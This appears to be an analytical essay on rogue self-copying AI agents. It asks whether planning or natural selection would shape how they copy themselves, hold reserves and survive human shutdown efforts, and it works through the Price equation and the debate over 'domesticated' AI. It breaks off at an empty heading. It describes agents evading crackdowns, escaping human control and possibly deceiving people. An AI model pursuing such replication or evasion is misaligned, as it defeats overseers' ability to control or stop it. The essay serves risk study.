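# Planning and natural selection as sources of reproductive strategy in rogue AI

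## Self-copying AI agents and the choices they face about reproduction

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by planning a step, acting through tools, observing the outcome and repeating. Most agents run on machines that a company or a person provides, and they stop when the job ends. An agent that makes working copies of itself is a replicator, whether or not it wants to copy itself. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, the agent's assigned job is to keep a computing service balanced under changing load, and copying itself is just a way to do that job.

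A replicator is rogue if it runs and copies itself without the authorisation of any person or organisation. This definition excludes some of what the press calls AI worms, because a criminal who deliberately releases a self-copying agent has authorised it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) accordingly treats deliberate release and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threats.

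In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed studying "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with obstacles it had not met before. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, set out the current version of the threat, in which a population of rogue agents obtains its own computing power and grows too large and scattered for anyone to shut down. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests for it as a precursor to losing control of AI systems.

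By late 2026, agents had copied themselves from machine to machine in controlled tests. That October, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 31 October 2026) still described such systems as belonging to the future.

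### What an agent copies, and what the copy needs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model consists of its weights, billions of numbers fixed by training that determine what text it produces for a given input. The harness is the software that repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The scaffold adds tools and extra modules, such as a memory where the agent keeps notes. An agent also has instructions, usually a plain text file that describes its task and how to do it.

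These parts differ enormously in size. The 744 billion weights of GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, take up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. An instruction file may take up a few kilobytes.

Whether an agent has to copy its weights depends on where the model runs. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that METR's original framework did not require it. One of the framework's tasks was to write an agent that called OpenAI's model over the internet. Such a copy is small, but it depends on the provider. If the provider closes the account, every copy stops at once. This is a shared risk, meaning one that strikes all copies in the same period rather than each copy independently. The 2025 experiments were stricter and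 required the agent to transfer the full set of weights, so that the copy could run on a local network with no outside connection. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an intermediate option, in which the copy downloads its weights again from a public library of models. An agent whose developer keeps the weights private would have to extract or recreate them before it could copy them.

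What a copy inherits depends on how it gets its weights. If an agent has altered its own weights by further training and transfers them to its copies, the copies inherit the alteration. If the copies download the public version of the model instead, they inherit only the agent's instructions, its notes and perhaps its harness.

A copy then needs a processor with enough memory to hold the weights, the software to run the model, and a continuing supply of computing power, which somebody has to pay for. It also needs to stay on. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability to self-replicate into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing the copy on a machine and persisting there for a long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes earning money and adapting to new circumstances or security measures.

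Poor hardware doesn't necessarily stop a copy from running, but it can make the copy very slow. Anthropic's researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen television boxes costing about $55 each, and together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that rate, a 500-token plan takes about 21 minutes to write. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on devices like these to take days to double its numbers. Computing power therefore limits nearly everything the agent does. The agent needs it for both thinking and copying, and whatever it uses for one is unavailable for the other.

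### One agent and eight units

Suppose an agent controls eight units of computing power a week, where one unit is barely enough to keep one copy running. It can copy itself now, save units for later, or stay inactive, which uses almost no computing power. Its reproductive strategy is the rule that determines when it copies itself, how much computing power it gives each copy, and how much it saves. Biologists call this a life-history strategy and study the same choices in salmon and oak trees. The rule can be simple or even implicit, such as a number in a settings file.

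Each of these rules involves a trade-off. An agent that copies itself early has copies that can soon make their own, while one that waits can provide better for each copy but may stop running before it makes any. It can divide eight units among many copies or give more to each of a few. Units held in reserve help the agent through a bad week but produce nothing in a good one. Spreading copies across many places prevents one local failure from stopping them all, but each new place takes effort to set up and is another place where somebody might notice. An inactive agent uses very little and attracts little attention, but active agents multiply in the meantime.

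Rules for reproduction are usually compared by fitness, the number of surviving copies an agent leaves per generation. A generation is the time from an agent's start to the start of its copies, which is one week here. The rules can rank differently over several generations, so any claim about fitness over a longer period has to state the period.

### How a strategy spreads though nobody chose it

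Richard Lewontin's 1970 paper *The Units of Selection* sets out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ from one another, their offspring must inherit those differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. These conditions don't require genes or even life, so any population that meets them will change in its make-up, including a population of programs.

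Suppose there are 1,000 replicators, identical except for one number in the instruction file. In 900 of them the number is four, so each week the agent makes four copies and gives each two units. In the other 100 the number is two, so the agent makes two copies and gives each four units. Every agent stops once it has spent its units, and every copy that survives its first week goes on to control eight units of its own. Copies with four units survive more often because they can lose a machine and carry on. Suppose 30% of the two-unit copies and 75% of the four-unit copies survive the week. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

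The fitness of the four-copy agents is then 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, and that of the two-copy agents is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Both lineages grow, a lineage being an agent together with all the copies descended from it. They grow at different rates:

| Generation | Agents making four copies | Agents making two copies | Share making two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 2,239 | 759 | 25% |
| 10 | 5,573 | 5,767 | 51% |
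| 20 | 34,504 | 332,526 | 91% |

Each generation multiplies the ratio of two-copy to four-copy agents by 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. Machines would run out long before the totals got very large, but if the shortage reduces both variants by the same proportion, their shares still change as they do in the table.

No agent in this population has compared two with four. A programmer could have chosen the number two arbitrarily, or it could have come from a corrupted file, and the agents that carry it need not represent survival, reproduction or each other. This is blind selection, in which a population changes because some inherited variants leave more copies than others, without anyone foreseeing the result.

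The result also depends on how safe the machines are. On safer machines, where 75% of the thinly supplied copies and 90% of the well-supplied ones survive, fitness is 3.0 for the four-copy agents and 1.8 for the two-copy agents, and the two-copy agents dwindle to a negligible share of the population.

Lewontin's conditions can also fail in software. If new copies ignore their parent's file and take a fresh one from a public source where nine files in ten contain a four, each generation starts again with 10% carrying something else, and no change accumulates. Variation is even less certain, because a computer can copy a file perfectly a million times, whereas animals can't avoid varying. Grey and Segerie write that replication together with adaptation creates evolutionary pressure, so that copies which earn more or better resist interference will replace the rest. This claim depends heavily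 on adaptation, because selection can't act on a population of exact copies that never change, however fast it grows. But agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep notes will probably come to differ within days.

### The same strategy by reasoning

Now suppose a single agent has eight units and no population behind it. Its goal is to leave as many surviving copies as it can, and it works out what to do before acting. Reid and colleagues use "plans" and "reasons" as shorthand for an agent producing outputs that we would associate with planning if they came from a human. They do not claim that anything like human thought underlies those outputs. This shorthand is enough here because only the resulting action matters.

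The agent first considers how to divide its resources. It estimates that a copy with two units has no slack and a 30% chance of lasting the week, while a copy with four units has a 75% chance. Four copies with two units each give 1.2 expected survivors, and two copies with four units each give 1.5, so making two copies is better.

Then it considers timing. If it saves everything for a week it will have sixteen units, enough for four stout copies, of which it can expect three to survive. Waiting has a cost, though, because someone may detect the agent and shut it down in the meantime. The agent puts the chance of this at one half, which cuts the three expected survivors to 1.5 by the end of the second week. If it copies now, it can expect 1.5 survivors after one week, and if these follow the same rule, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 after two. So it makes two copies at once with four units each. (Had it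 put the chance of detection below a quarter, waiting would have won.)

This rule took over the population in the table, where the two-copy agents needed ten generations to grow from a tenth of the population to half, and thousands of badly supplied copies failed along the way. The planner only had to do some multiplication. It used foresight, which means choosing an action by using a model to predict its consequences.

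The agent's model may be wrong. If the agent had believed that thin copies survive half the time, it would have expected 2.0 survivors from four of them and chosen the worse rule. Any estimate above 37.5% would have led to the same mistake, because at that rate four thin copies look as good as two stout ones. Blind selection can't make this mistake because it doesn't use estimates, but it can only spread variants that already exist. If none of the 1,000 agents had carried the two-copy rule, selection could not have spread it until a change to some agent's files produced it.

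The planner also started out with a goal, and I could not have explained its choices without one. An agent that cared only about finishing a calculation might have made the same estimates and produced no copies.

 Selection asks for no goal of any kind.

The literature on AI risk describes both planning and natural selection. Grey and Segerie mention that AI systems might plan ahead by making many back-up variants of themselves in case humans deactivate some, and shortly afterwards they describe selection, in which copies that survive better displace the others. Dan Hendrycks, whose *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is the best-known statement of the evolutionary case, expects competition to shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. A population of rogue agents would probably involve both processes, because agents would reason about when to copy themselves and their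 lineages would grow or die out depending on those decisions.

Planning by rogue agents could lead to the same reproductive strategies as natural selection, reach those strategies faster, or override them. If planning leads to the same strategies, an outsider who knows the survival rates can predict how the agents will reproduce without knowing their goals. If planning only speeds things up, the same prediction holds, but it may come true in an afternoon instead of over months, leaving less time to respond. If agents can choose and keep a strategy that selection would weed out, survival rates are a poor guide, and forecasters need to know the agents' goals.

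## What makes an evolutionary process blind or foresighted

In the earlier example, the population of 1,000 replicators changed by blind selection, while the lone agent with eight units used foresight. Few real cases would be so easy to classify. Biologists and philosophers also use "blind" in three different senses, and some of the disagreement about evolving AI comes from people using different senses of the word.

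### Three things that people call blind

Variation is blind, or random, if a change is no more likely to arise because it would be useful. *Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2007) recounts the experiment that established that variation is blind in bacteria. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate colonies and then exposed each one to a virus. If the virus had caused the bacteria to become resistant, all the colonies should have had similar numbers of resistant cells. The numbers instead varied widely, as they should if resistance came from chance mutations before the exposure, because a colony where the mutation happened early had time to produce many resistant descendants.

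Selection is blind if nobody chooses which variants continue, as when a cold winter kills thin-coated animals. Selection can be deliberate even when variation is random. A dog breeder decides which puppies will become parents, but the puppies still differ because of random mutations.

Behaviour is blind if it doesn't depend on any model of the future. An oak sheds its leaves in autumn without predicting the winter. Similarly, an agent that makes two copies of itself because its instruction file contains the number two is reproducing blindly, even if it is intelligent in other ways.

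| Case | Do changes arise because someone expects them to help? | Does anyone choose which variants continue? | Do individuals act on a model of the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that meet a virus | No | No | No |
| Dogs in a kennel | No | Yes | Not about breeding |
| The 1,000 replicators with a two or a four in the file | No | No | Not about copying |
| Rogue agents that rewrite their successors' instructions | Yes | No | Yes |

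The bottom row matters most for rogue AI. An agent that tells its successors to copy less because it expects trouble produces guided variation, meaning inherited changes that an agent makes because it expects them to help. But if a hundred such agents make different guesses and some of their lineages die out, nobody has chosen the survivors. Whether the agents have foresight is a separate question from whether the population is under blind selection, and both can be true at once.

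### Whether foresight stops a process from being Darwinian

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that even foresight rests on blind variation. In a 1960 paper on creative thought, he described every gain in knowledge as a case of "blind variation and selective retention". The process needs a source of variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve and reproduce those selected. Campbell preferred "blind" to "random" because the variants needn't be equally likely. He required only that a correct attempt be no more likely at one point in a series than at another, and that a failed attempt not guide the next one.

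People don't think like this most of the time. A chess player considers only three or four sensible moves out of thirty. Campbell answered that such shortcuts are themselves knowledge produced by earlier rounds of blind trial and error, and that a smaller blind search still goes on inside them. The chess player tries moves on an imagined board and rejects the bad ones without losing any pieces. Similarly, the planner with eight units rejected the worse way of dividing them before making any copies.

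It's hard to see what could count against Campbell's scheme, because it attributes any part of a plan that came from knowledge to past trial and error and counts the rest as blind.

Many social scientists who reject evolutionary theories of culture argue that culture doesn't evolve because evolution is blind, whereas people plan. Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, quotes an anthropologist, a historian, a sociologist and a psychologist who all reason roughly this way. He thinks this confuses foresight with clairvoyance. A clairvoyant would see the future and be right every time, so every new variant would already be the best one available and selection would have nothing to act on. Someone with foresight extrapolates from experience, reasons about what may happen, and is often wrong. As long as some predictions fail, some variants do worse than others and selection can act on the difference.

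Mesoudi also argues that biological evolution has some foresight. Starved *E. coli* activate an enzyme that raises their mutation rate, so they produce more variants when a new one is most likely to help, although each mutation is no better aimed than before. Rats that fall ill readily connect the illness with a taste or smell, but much less readily with a sight or sound. This bias is usually correct, because food causes most stomach trouble. Natural selection produced both mechanisms, and both work because the future tends to resemble the past. *Evolutionary Connectionism* raises the harder question of whether evolution can prepare organisms for environments they have never met, or only for the range they have already experienced. A planner can at least represent an unprecedented event, such as the first coordinated attempt to shut down every copy of an AI. Mesoudi grants that this kind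 of imagining, which psychologists call mental time travel, has no close parallel in biological evolution.

He also argues that human foresight isn't very good. Thomas Edison meant his phonograph for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Luck played a large part in the discovery of X-rays, penicillin and Teflon. People routinely underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Predictions are even harder when they involve other people, who will react to what they expect the planner to do. Mesoudi admits that a researcher can pick historical cases to suit a conclusion, and he suggests simulating populations whose members range from completely blind to clairvoyant.

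It's unclear how far this carries over to AI agents. An agent could estimate quite accurately how often a copy with two units fails, because it can make a few copies and count the failures. Predicting when people will organise a crackdown, and how they will treat agents that have prepared for one, is much more like the problems where Mesoudi finds human foresight weakest.

By 2021 Mesoudi had moved somewhat closer to his opponents. He now argued that cultural variation is itself directed, by several sources that deserve more attention. He therefore rejected the claim, held by some fellow evolutionists, that cultural variants arise blindly and selection alone gives change its direction. He also rejected the claim that directed variation rules out cultural evolution.

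In *Guided variation* (2011), the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner distinguishes three meanings of blind variation and examines three arguments that human creativity fits the Darwinian pattern even though people direct it. She concludes that these arguments either fail or end in rather trivial claims. The appeal to fallible foresight looks vulnerable to this criticism. If "blind" only means "not infallible", then engineers, chess players and rogue agents are all blind, and the label doesn't help predict what they will do.

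But Mesoudi needs only the modest claim that selection keeps operating among fallible planners, which is useful even if it's obvious. This claim doesn't establish how much selection matters. Selection may be hardly visible if the planners revise their strategies heavily and differ little in survival, and planning may be hardly visible if the reverse is true.

### Separating selection from revision with the Price equation

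George Price, an American chemist who took up population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects. It applies to any trait that one can express as a number, such as the share of its resources that an agent holds back instead of spending on copies. The change in the population's average from one generation to the next is:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

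The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the value of the trait in one parent agent.
- w is that agent's fitness, the number of surviving copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all the parents.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is negative if agents with a high z tend to leave fewer copies.
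- Δz is the average value of the trait in an agent's copies minus the agent's own value. It is zero if the copies inherit the trait exactly.
- E means the average over all the parents, so E(wΔz) is the average of w × Δz.

Each parent contributes w copies with an average trait of z + Δz, so the average among the copies is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. This is the sum of E(wz)/w̄ and E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtracting the parents' average from E(wz)/w̄ leaves Cov(w, z)/w̄, which is the selection term. The other part, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the transmission term, which measures how copies differ from their parents.

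Suppose half the agents in a population hold back 0.2 of their resources and leave three copies each. The other half hold back 0.6 and leave one copy each. Parents stop once they have copied. The average amount held back (z) is 0.4 and the average fitness (w) is 2. The average of w × z is half of 3 × 0.2 plus half of 1 × 0.6, which is 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 − (2 × 0.4) = −0.2. Dividing by the average fitness gives a selection term of −0.1. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the average amount held back falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Averaging over the copies directly gives the same answer, since three in every four hold back 0.2 and one holds back 0.6.

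Now suppose the copies revise the trait before they act on it. If every copy expects a crackdown and holds back 0.15 more than its parent did, the transmission term is +0.15, and the average goes up although selection pushed it down. Other revisions give other results:

| Revision by every copy | Selection term | Transmission term | New average | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | None |
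| +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.15 | 0.45 | Overrides selection |
| +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.35 | Delays it |
| −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.25 | Accelerates it |

A revision of exactly +0.10 would hold the average still, and an observer who tracked only the average would conclude that nothing was happening.

Foresight has a small effect on the population's average if the agents that use it leave few copies, because the transmission term weights each parent by the number of copies it leaves. If only the copies of the thrifty agents revise, they have to add 0.4 each to hold the average at 0.4. If only the copies of the free-spending agents revise, 0.13 each is enough, because there are three times as many of them.

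The equation doesn't show whether the revision was wise. In the case where every copy added 0.15, three-quarters of the population now hold back 0.35 and a quarter hold back 0.75, for an average of 0.45. If no crackdown comes and the agents that hold back 0.75 again leave one copy each to the others' three, selection will lower the average to 0.39. If the crackdown does come and those agents now leave three copies each to the others' one, selection will raise the average to 0.55. Predicting the second generation therefore requires the new fitness values, which the equation can't supply.

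This is because the Price equation is an identity, which follows from the definitions of its symbols and holds for any population, even one with made-up numbers. For the same reason, a large transmission term is not evidence of planning. The term would also be +0.15 if a fault in the copying software added 0.15 to the number in every file, or if new copies took their settings from another lineage that happened to be thriftier. Showing that the agents planned the change would require evidence from outside the equation, such as revisions that get larger when the agents have reason to expect a crackdown and smaller when they don't.

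The selection term doesn't prove that selection is blind either. If a company ran these agents as a product and deliberately made three copies of each free-spending agent and one copy of each thrifty agent, the result would be the same −0.1. The equation doesn't show who, if anyone, did the selecting, and the main dispute about AI evolution is over that question.

### The dispute over domesticated AI

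Hendrycks uses Lewontin's three conditions to argue that competition will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet these conditions but argue that this implies little. The conditions don't specify where variants come from or who selects them, so pedigree dogs meet them just as wolves do.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who proposed in 2009 that evolving populations occupy a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of this space is a way a population can be more or less like the textbook case of natural selection. The dimensions include how closely offspring resemble their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Most computer viruses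 count as a marginal case, because they copy themselves but have no source of variation.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is also far from the textbook case of Darwinian evolution. Firms take ideas from one another, so lines of descent cross instead of branching like an animal family tree. New systems often come from large redesigns instead of small modifications. Most important, in their view, intelligent people direct the process by deciding what to try and, with greater effect, what to keep. The more people direct the process, the less Darwinian it becomes, even though Lewontin's conditions still hold.

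Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, for which the usual biological test is who controls reproduction. People decide which dogs breed, and a dog that attacks people is likely to leave no puppies, so many breeds have become gentle. Most house cats choose their own mates, which makes them incompletely domesticated at best. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't bring about GPT-5 by copying itself faster than its rivals. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by natural selection: he establishes it in the minimal sense, which includes dog breeding, and then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only where there is no breeder.

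They don't equate domesticated with safe. An army that develops autonomous weapons and keeps the deadliest ones is breeding them, just as people breed fighting dogs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. In their breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They are far less confident that AI will remain in the breeder scenario. Boudry answers them at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published his condensed version as a commentary in July 2026, together with a reply.

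Part of the disagreement is over what to call selection by many people with different aims. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Hobbyists, social media platforms and criminals will keep different versions, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that it looks exactly like husbandry, since thousands of farmers produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, often without much thought and with no central authority to set their goals. By this reasoning, a criminal who keeps the most effective version of a fraudulent chatbot is also a breeder, though one with bad intentions.

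Boudry is right that having many selectors isn't the same as having none. But the farmers are an awkward example for him, because they often changed a crop without meaning to. Darwin called this unconscious selection and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People can have a reason for each choice without anyone foreseeing the combined effect.

Attempts at control are a clearer example, and the two sides agree on it. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics. Doctors choose the drug deliberately, and the bacteria that resist it survive and multiply. In the same way, people who shut down every rogue agent they can find would leave behind the agents that are hardest to find. These people use foresight in trying to eliminate every agent, but nobody chooses which agents remain.

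They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The system improves its own ability to write code, and Müller and colleagues see it as one sign that development is slowly moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people picked the tests, which are standard coding benchmarks, so people still determine which versions have successors. On these facts his label seems better, because the language model supplies the variation but doesn't control reproduction.

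A further objection is that farmers select animals for milk or coat colour, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that keeps people in control of animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. This is weak evidence, because playing better chess does not improve a program's grasp of anything outside the game, and the worry is about systems that get better at reasoning about people and computers.

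In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) focus on how breeding could go wrong. As systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside, and behavioural tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Deception, whether evolved or trained, could give a system leverage over people and eventually the chance to copy itself with heritable variation. They note that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. They want regulation now because the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

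In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers will have to select on behaviour, but says that all breeders did so until recently. He doubts that language models deceive in the sense that matters. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings understands nothing about them, but its genes spread if the markings work. Once a company has deployed a model, the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone, so Boudry sees only the appearance of deception. He distrusts the precautionary principle that his critics invoke, because it covers the risks of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. Even so, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

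The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about how close an ecosystem scenario is, and neither side has a way to measure it. Boudry writes that AI has lived under total domestication for its entire history. The copying experiments don't refute him, since people set them up and ended them. But his description wouldn't reveal a gradual loss of control either. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each deployment for five things:

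- whether agents can start new instances of themselves
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
- whether anything rewrites or modifies them
- whether rewards, market success or evasion determine which versions last
- how much access the agents have to the outside world

They would allow a system to be released only within explicit limits, such as a ban on agents that obtain cloud computing by themselves, and would require developers to keep records of lineages. Their list covers Lewontin's conditions in a form an auditor could check, though they don't say how much of each property would be too much.

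### When the escaped agent is the one directing

Humans do not control the copying of a rogue replicator, since by definition no person or organisation authorises it. Boudry and Friederich call such a system feral and agree that it might come under blind selection if it has a source of variation. But they think it plausible that an intelligent agent would plan its own evolution by explicit criteria, in which case human breeders would have lost control without the process becoming any more blind. They ask why a superintelligent system would rely on a process as clumsy as natural selection when it could design its successors itself.

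Müller and colleagues expect something similar on a smaller scale. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they suggest that a language model could predict what functions it needs to replicate and survive, and then find code that provides them. This is guided variation within an ecosystem scenario, so leaving human control doesn't make variation random. The two camps disagree less on this point than they appear to in their exchange.

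Directed selection is less reassuring when an escaped agent does the directing. Domestication made dogs gentle because breeders wanted gentle dogs. If the agent is the breeder, its successors will have whatever traits it wants, provided that its methods work. Boudry and Friederich's own warning about military AI applies more strongly here, because an army is at least made up of people whom a government can hold to account. Their argument gives a reason not to assume that an escaped agent's descendants will automatically acquire the drives of wild animals, but it doesn't show that they'll be harmless, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does.

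The suggestion that escaped agents will direct their own evolution is also hard to reconcile with Boudry's later essay, which argues that current AI systems have no drives of their own and would wait indefinitely for someone to ask them something. An agent like that has no criteria for redesigning its successors, unless a leftover instruction supplies some. If it did start copying itself, perhaps because of a badly worded task, only a lack of heritable variation would prevent blind selection. Self-direction requires an agent with fairly stable aims that extend to its successors. The stronger the case that AI systems lack such aims, the more likely it is that selection rather than planning would shape a rogue population. Boudry could reply that his essay describes present systems while his paper with Friederich looks further ahead. That would be consistent, but it implies that any evolution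 among the agents of the next few years would be blind.

Directing one's own successors also differs from directing a population. A dog breeder decides which animals in the kennel reproduce and which don't. An escaped agent may redesign its own copies, but it can't control whether agents from other lineages reproduce unless it can stop them from copying or persuade them to stop. Boudry and Friederich picture a single system, or AI systems in general, as master of its own fate. When several lineages compete, each can be foresighted even though no one decides which of them will reproduce.

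In the worked example, suppose that the agents holding back 0.6 are planners who foresee a crackdown two generations away, and that every copy follows its parent's rule. Until the crackdown, each planner leaves one copy and each spender leaves three, so the planners' share of the population falls from a half to a quarter and then to a tenth. They could stop the decline by spending more, but then they would be unprepared. If the crackdown arrives on time and stops every agent that held back less than half its resources, only the planners' lineage remains. If the authorities delay it by another five generations, so that the planners' forecast is wrong only about the date, the planners will make up about one agent in 2,200 by the time it arrives.

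## When planning and selection arrive at the same strategy

The planners who prepared for a crackdown dwindled because they aimed to have many copies after it, while selection favoured whichever agents left the most copies in the current generation. A planner that aims for the result that selection favours, over the same period, may well settle on the strategy that selection produces. Biologists rely on this match, usually working out what a planner would do in order to predict what selection has produced.

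### Organisms and firms as maximisers

Suppose a bird can lay four eggs or six, but the parents can't find enough food for six chicks. Three chicks survive from a brood of four and only two from a brood of six. If the bird wanted as many surviving chicks as possible, it would lay four eggs, and birds of that species probably do. They do this without calculating anything, because lineages that laid too many or too few eggs left fewer descendants. The remaining lineages behave as if they were maximising the number of surviving chicks.

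The University of Bristol's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a summary of the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, calls this agential thinking. It means deliberately applying concepts taken from rational human beings, such as goals, interests and strategies, to the rest of the living world. One can treat either the organism or natural selection itself as the agent, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha concludes that one treatment can fit where the other does not. For example, a slightly taller tree gets more light than its neighbours, so selection favours height at every step. But a forest of tall trees has put resources into trunks that could have gone into seeds, and each tree may leave fewer seeds than its short ancestors did. Replicators that compete for the same machines could get into a similar race.

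The biologist Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to justify as-if maximisation mathematically by linking changes in gene frequencies to the choice of an optimal strategy. Birch (2015) argues that these links don't establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation, and suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether a particular trait evolved under those conditions. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, similarly distinguishes between global approaches, which derive the maximised quantity from general results, and local ones. The local approach looks safer for rogue agents, since their inheritance and the dangers they face may be quite unlike those of animals.

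Economists have had much the same argument about firms. Textbooks in the 1940s assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics replied that no manager knows enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that economists could often do without the assumption, because firms that make losses disappear whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be, even if none of the travellers knows. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will seem to move there too, although no traveller has changed course.

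Alchian held that managers' foresight and planning could produce the observed behaviour but weren't necessary for it. In his account, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit and does better than its actual competitors, whereas the textbooks required the largest possible profit. This limits the match between planning and selection, because the strategy that takes over a population of replicators is the best of those present, and a planner might find a better one that none of them carries.

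Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that this argument works only if success persists and spreads. If a firm does well by luck and nobody knows why, other firms can't copy what it did. This is Lewontin's condition of inheritance again. Software agents may meet it more easily than firms, because copying a file reproduces a successful habit even if nobody understands it.

### What has to match

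A planner will choose what selection would favour if it maximises the same quantity, chooses from the same options, plans over the same period and has accurate beliefs. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. An agent that copies itself only to finish a calculation will stop once it has enough copies, while selection favours lineages that keep copying. The agents that prepared for the crackdown planned more than one generation ahead. A planner's beliefs can also be wrong, but they only have to be accurate enough to rank its options correctly.

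The condition about quantity is harder to meet than it looks, because the number of surviving copies depends on luck. Alchian wrote of firms that when one plan has a higher average profit but a wider spread of outcomes than another, it makes no sense to ask which one maximizes profit. For replicators, which plan is better depends on whether bad luck strikes every copy at once.

### When all the copies share the risk

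Suppose each period is equally likely to be good or bad, and all agents face the same conditions. Strategy A puts all its resources into copying, so the size of its lineage multiplies by 4 in a good period and by 0.2 in a bad one. Strategy B holds reserves, and its lineage multiplies by 1.5 in a good period and by 0.9 in a bad one.

On average, A multiplies by (4 + 0.2)/2 = 2.1 per period and B by (1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2, so a planner that maximises the expected number of copies picks A. But growth compounds, so a good period followed by a bad one multiplies A by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and B by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. After five good and five bad periods, A has 0.8⁵ = 0.33 times its starting number of copies and B has 1.35⁵ = 4.5 times.

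| Good periods out of ten | Chance of this | A, as a multiple of its start | B, as a multiple of its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.5% | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 20.5% | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 131 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 2,621 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,048,576 | 58 |

A finishes ahead only if at least seven of the ten periods are good, which happens 17% of the time. In a run of a hundred periods, it needs at least 61 good ones, which happens less than 2% of the time. So selection usually leaves B, even though A has the higher expected fitness in every generation.

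Looking further ahead only strengthens the planner's case for A. Over ten periods, A's expected multiple is 2.1¹⁰, or about 1,668, against 6.2 for B. Nearly all of that average (99%) comes from the one history in eighteen with eight or more good periods. The planner's arithmetic is correct. It accepts a probable decline in return for a small chance of an enormous lineage, and whether an agent would accept this depends on its attitude to risk, which is part of its goal.

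A planner that maximised the expected logarithm of its population would pick B. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so the average logarithm of the growth factor tracks compound growth. That average is about −0.11 per period for A and +0.15 for B, which corresponds to typical growth factors of 0.89 and 1.16.

A limit on space could also lead planning and selection to the same strategy. If the available machines can hold only twenty times the starting number of copies, the limit caps A's rare large gains. A's expected multiple after ten periods then falls below 5, while B's stays close to 6. A planner that wanted as many copies as possible and knew about the limit would therefore choose B as well.

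### When each copy runs its own risk

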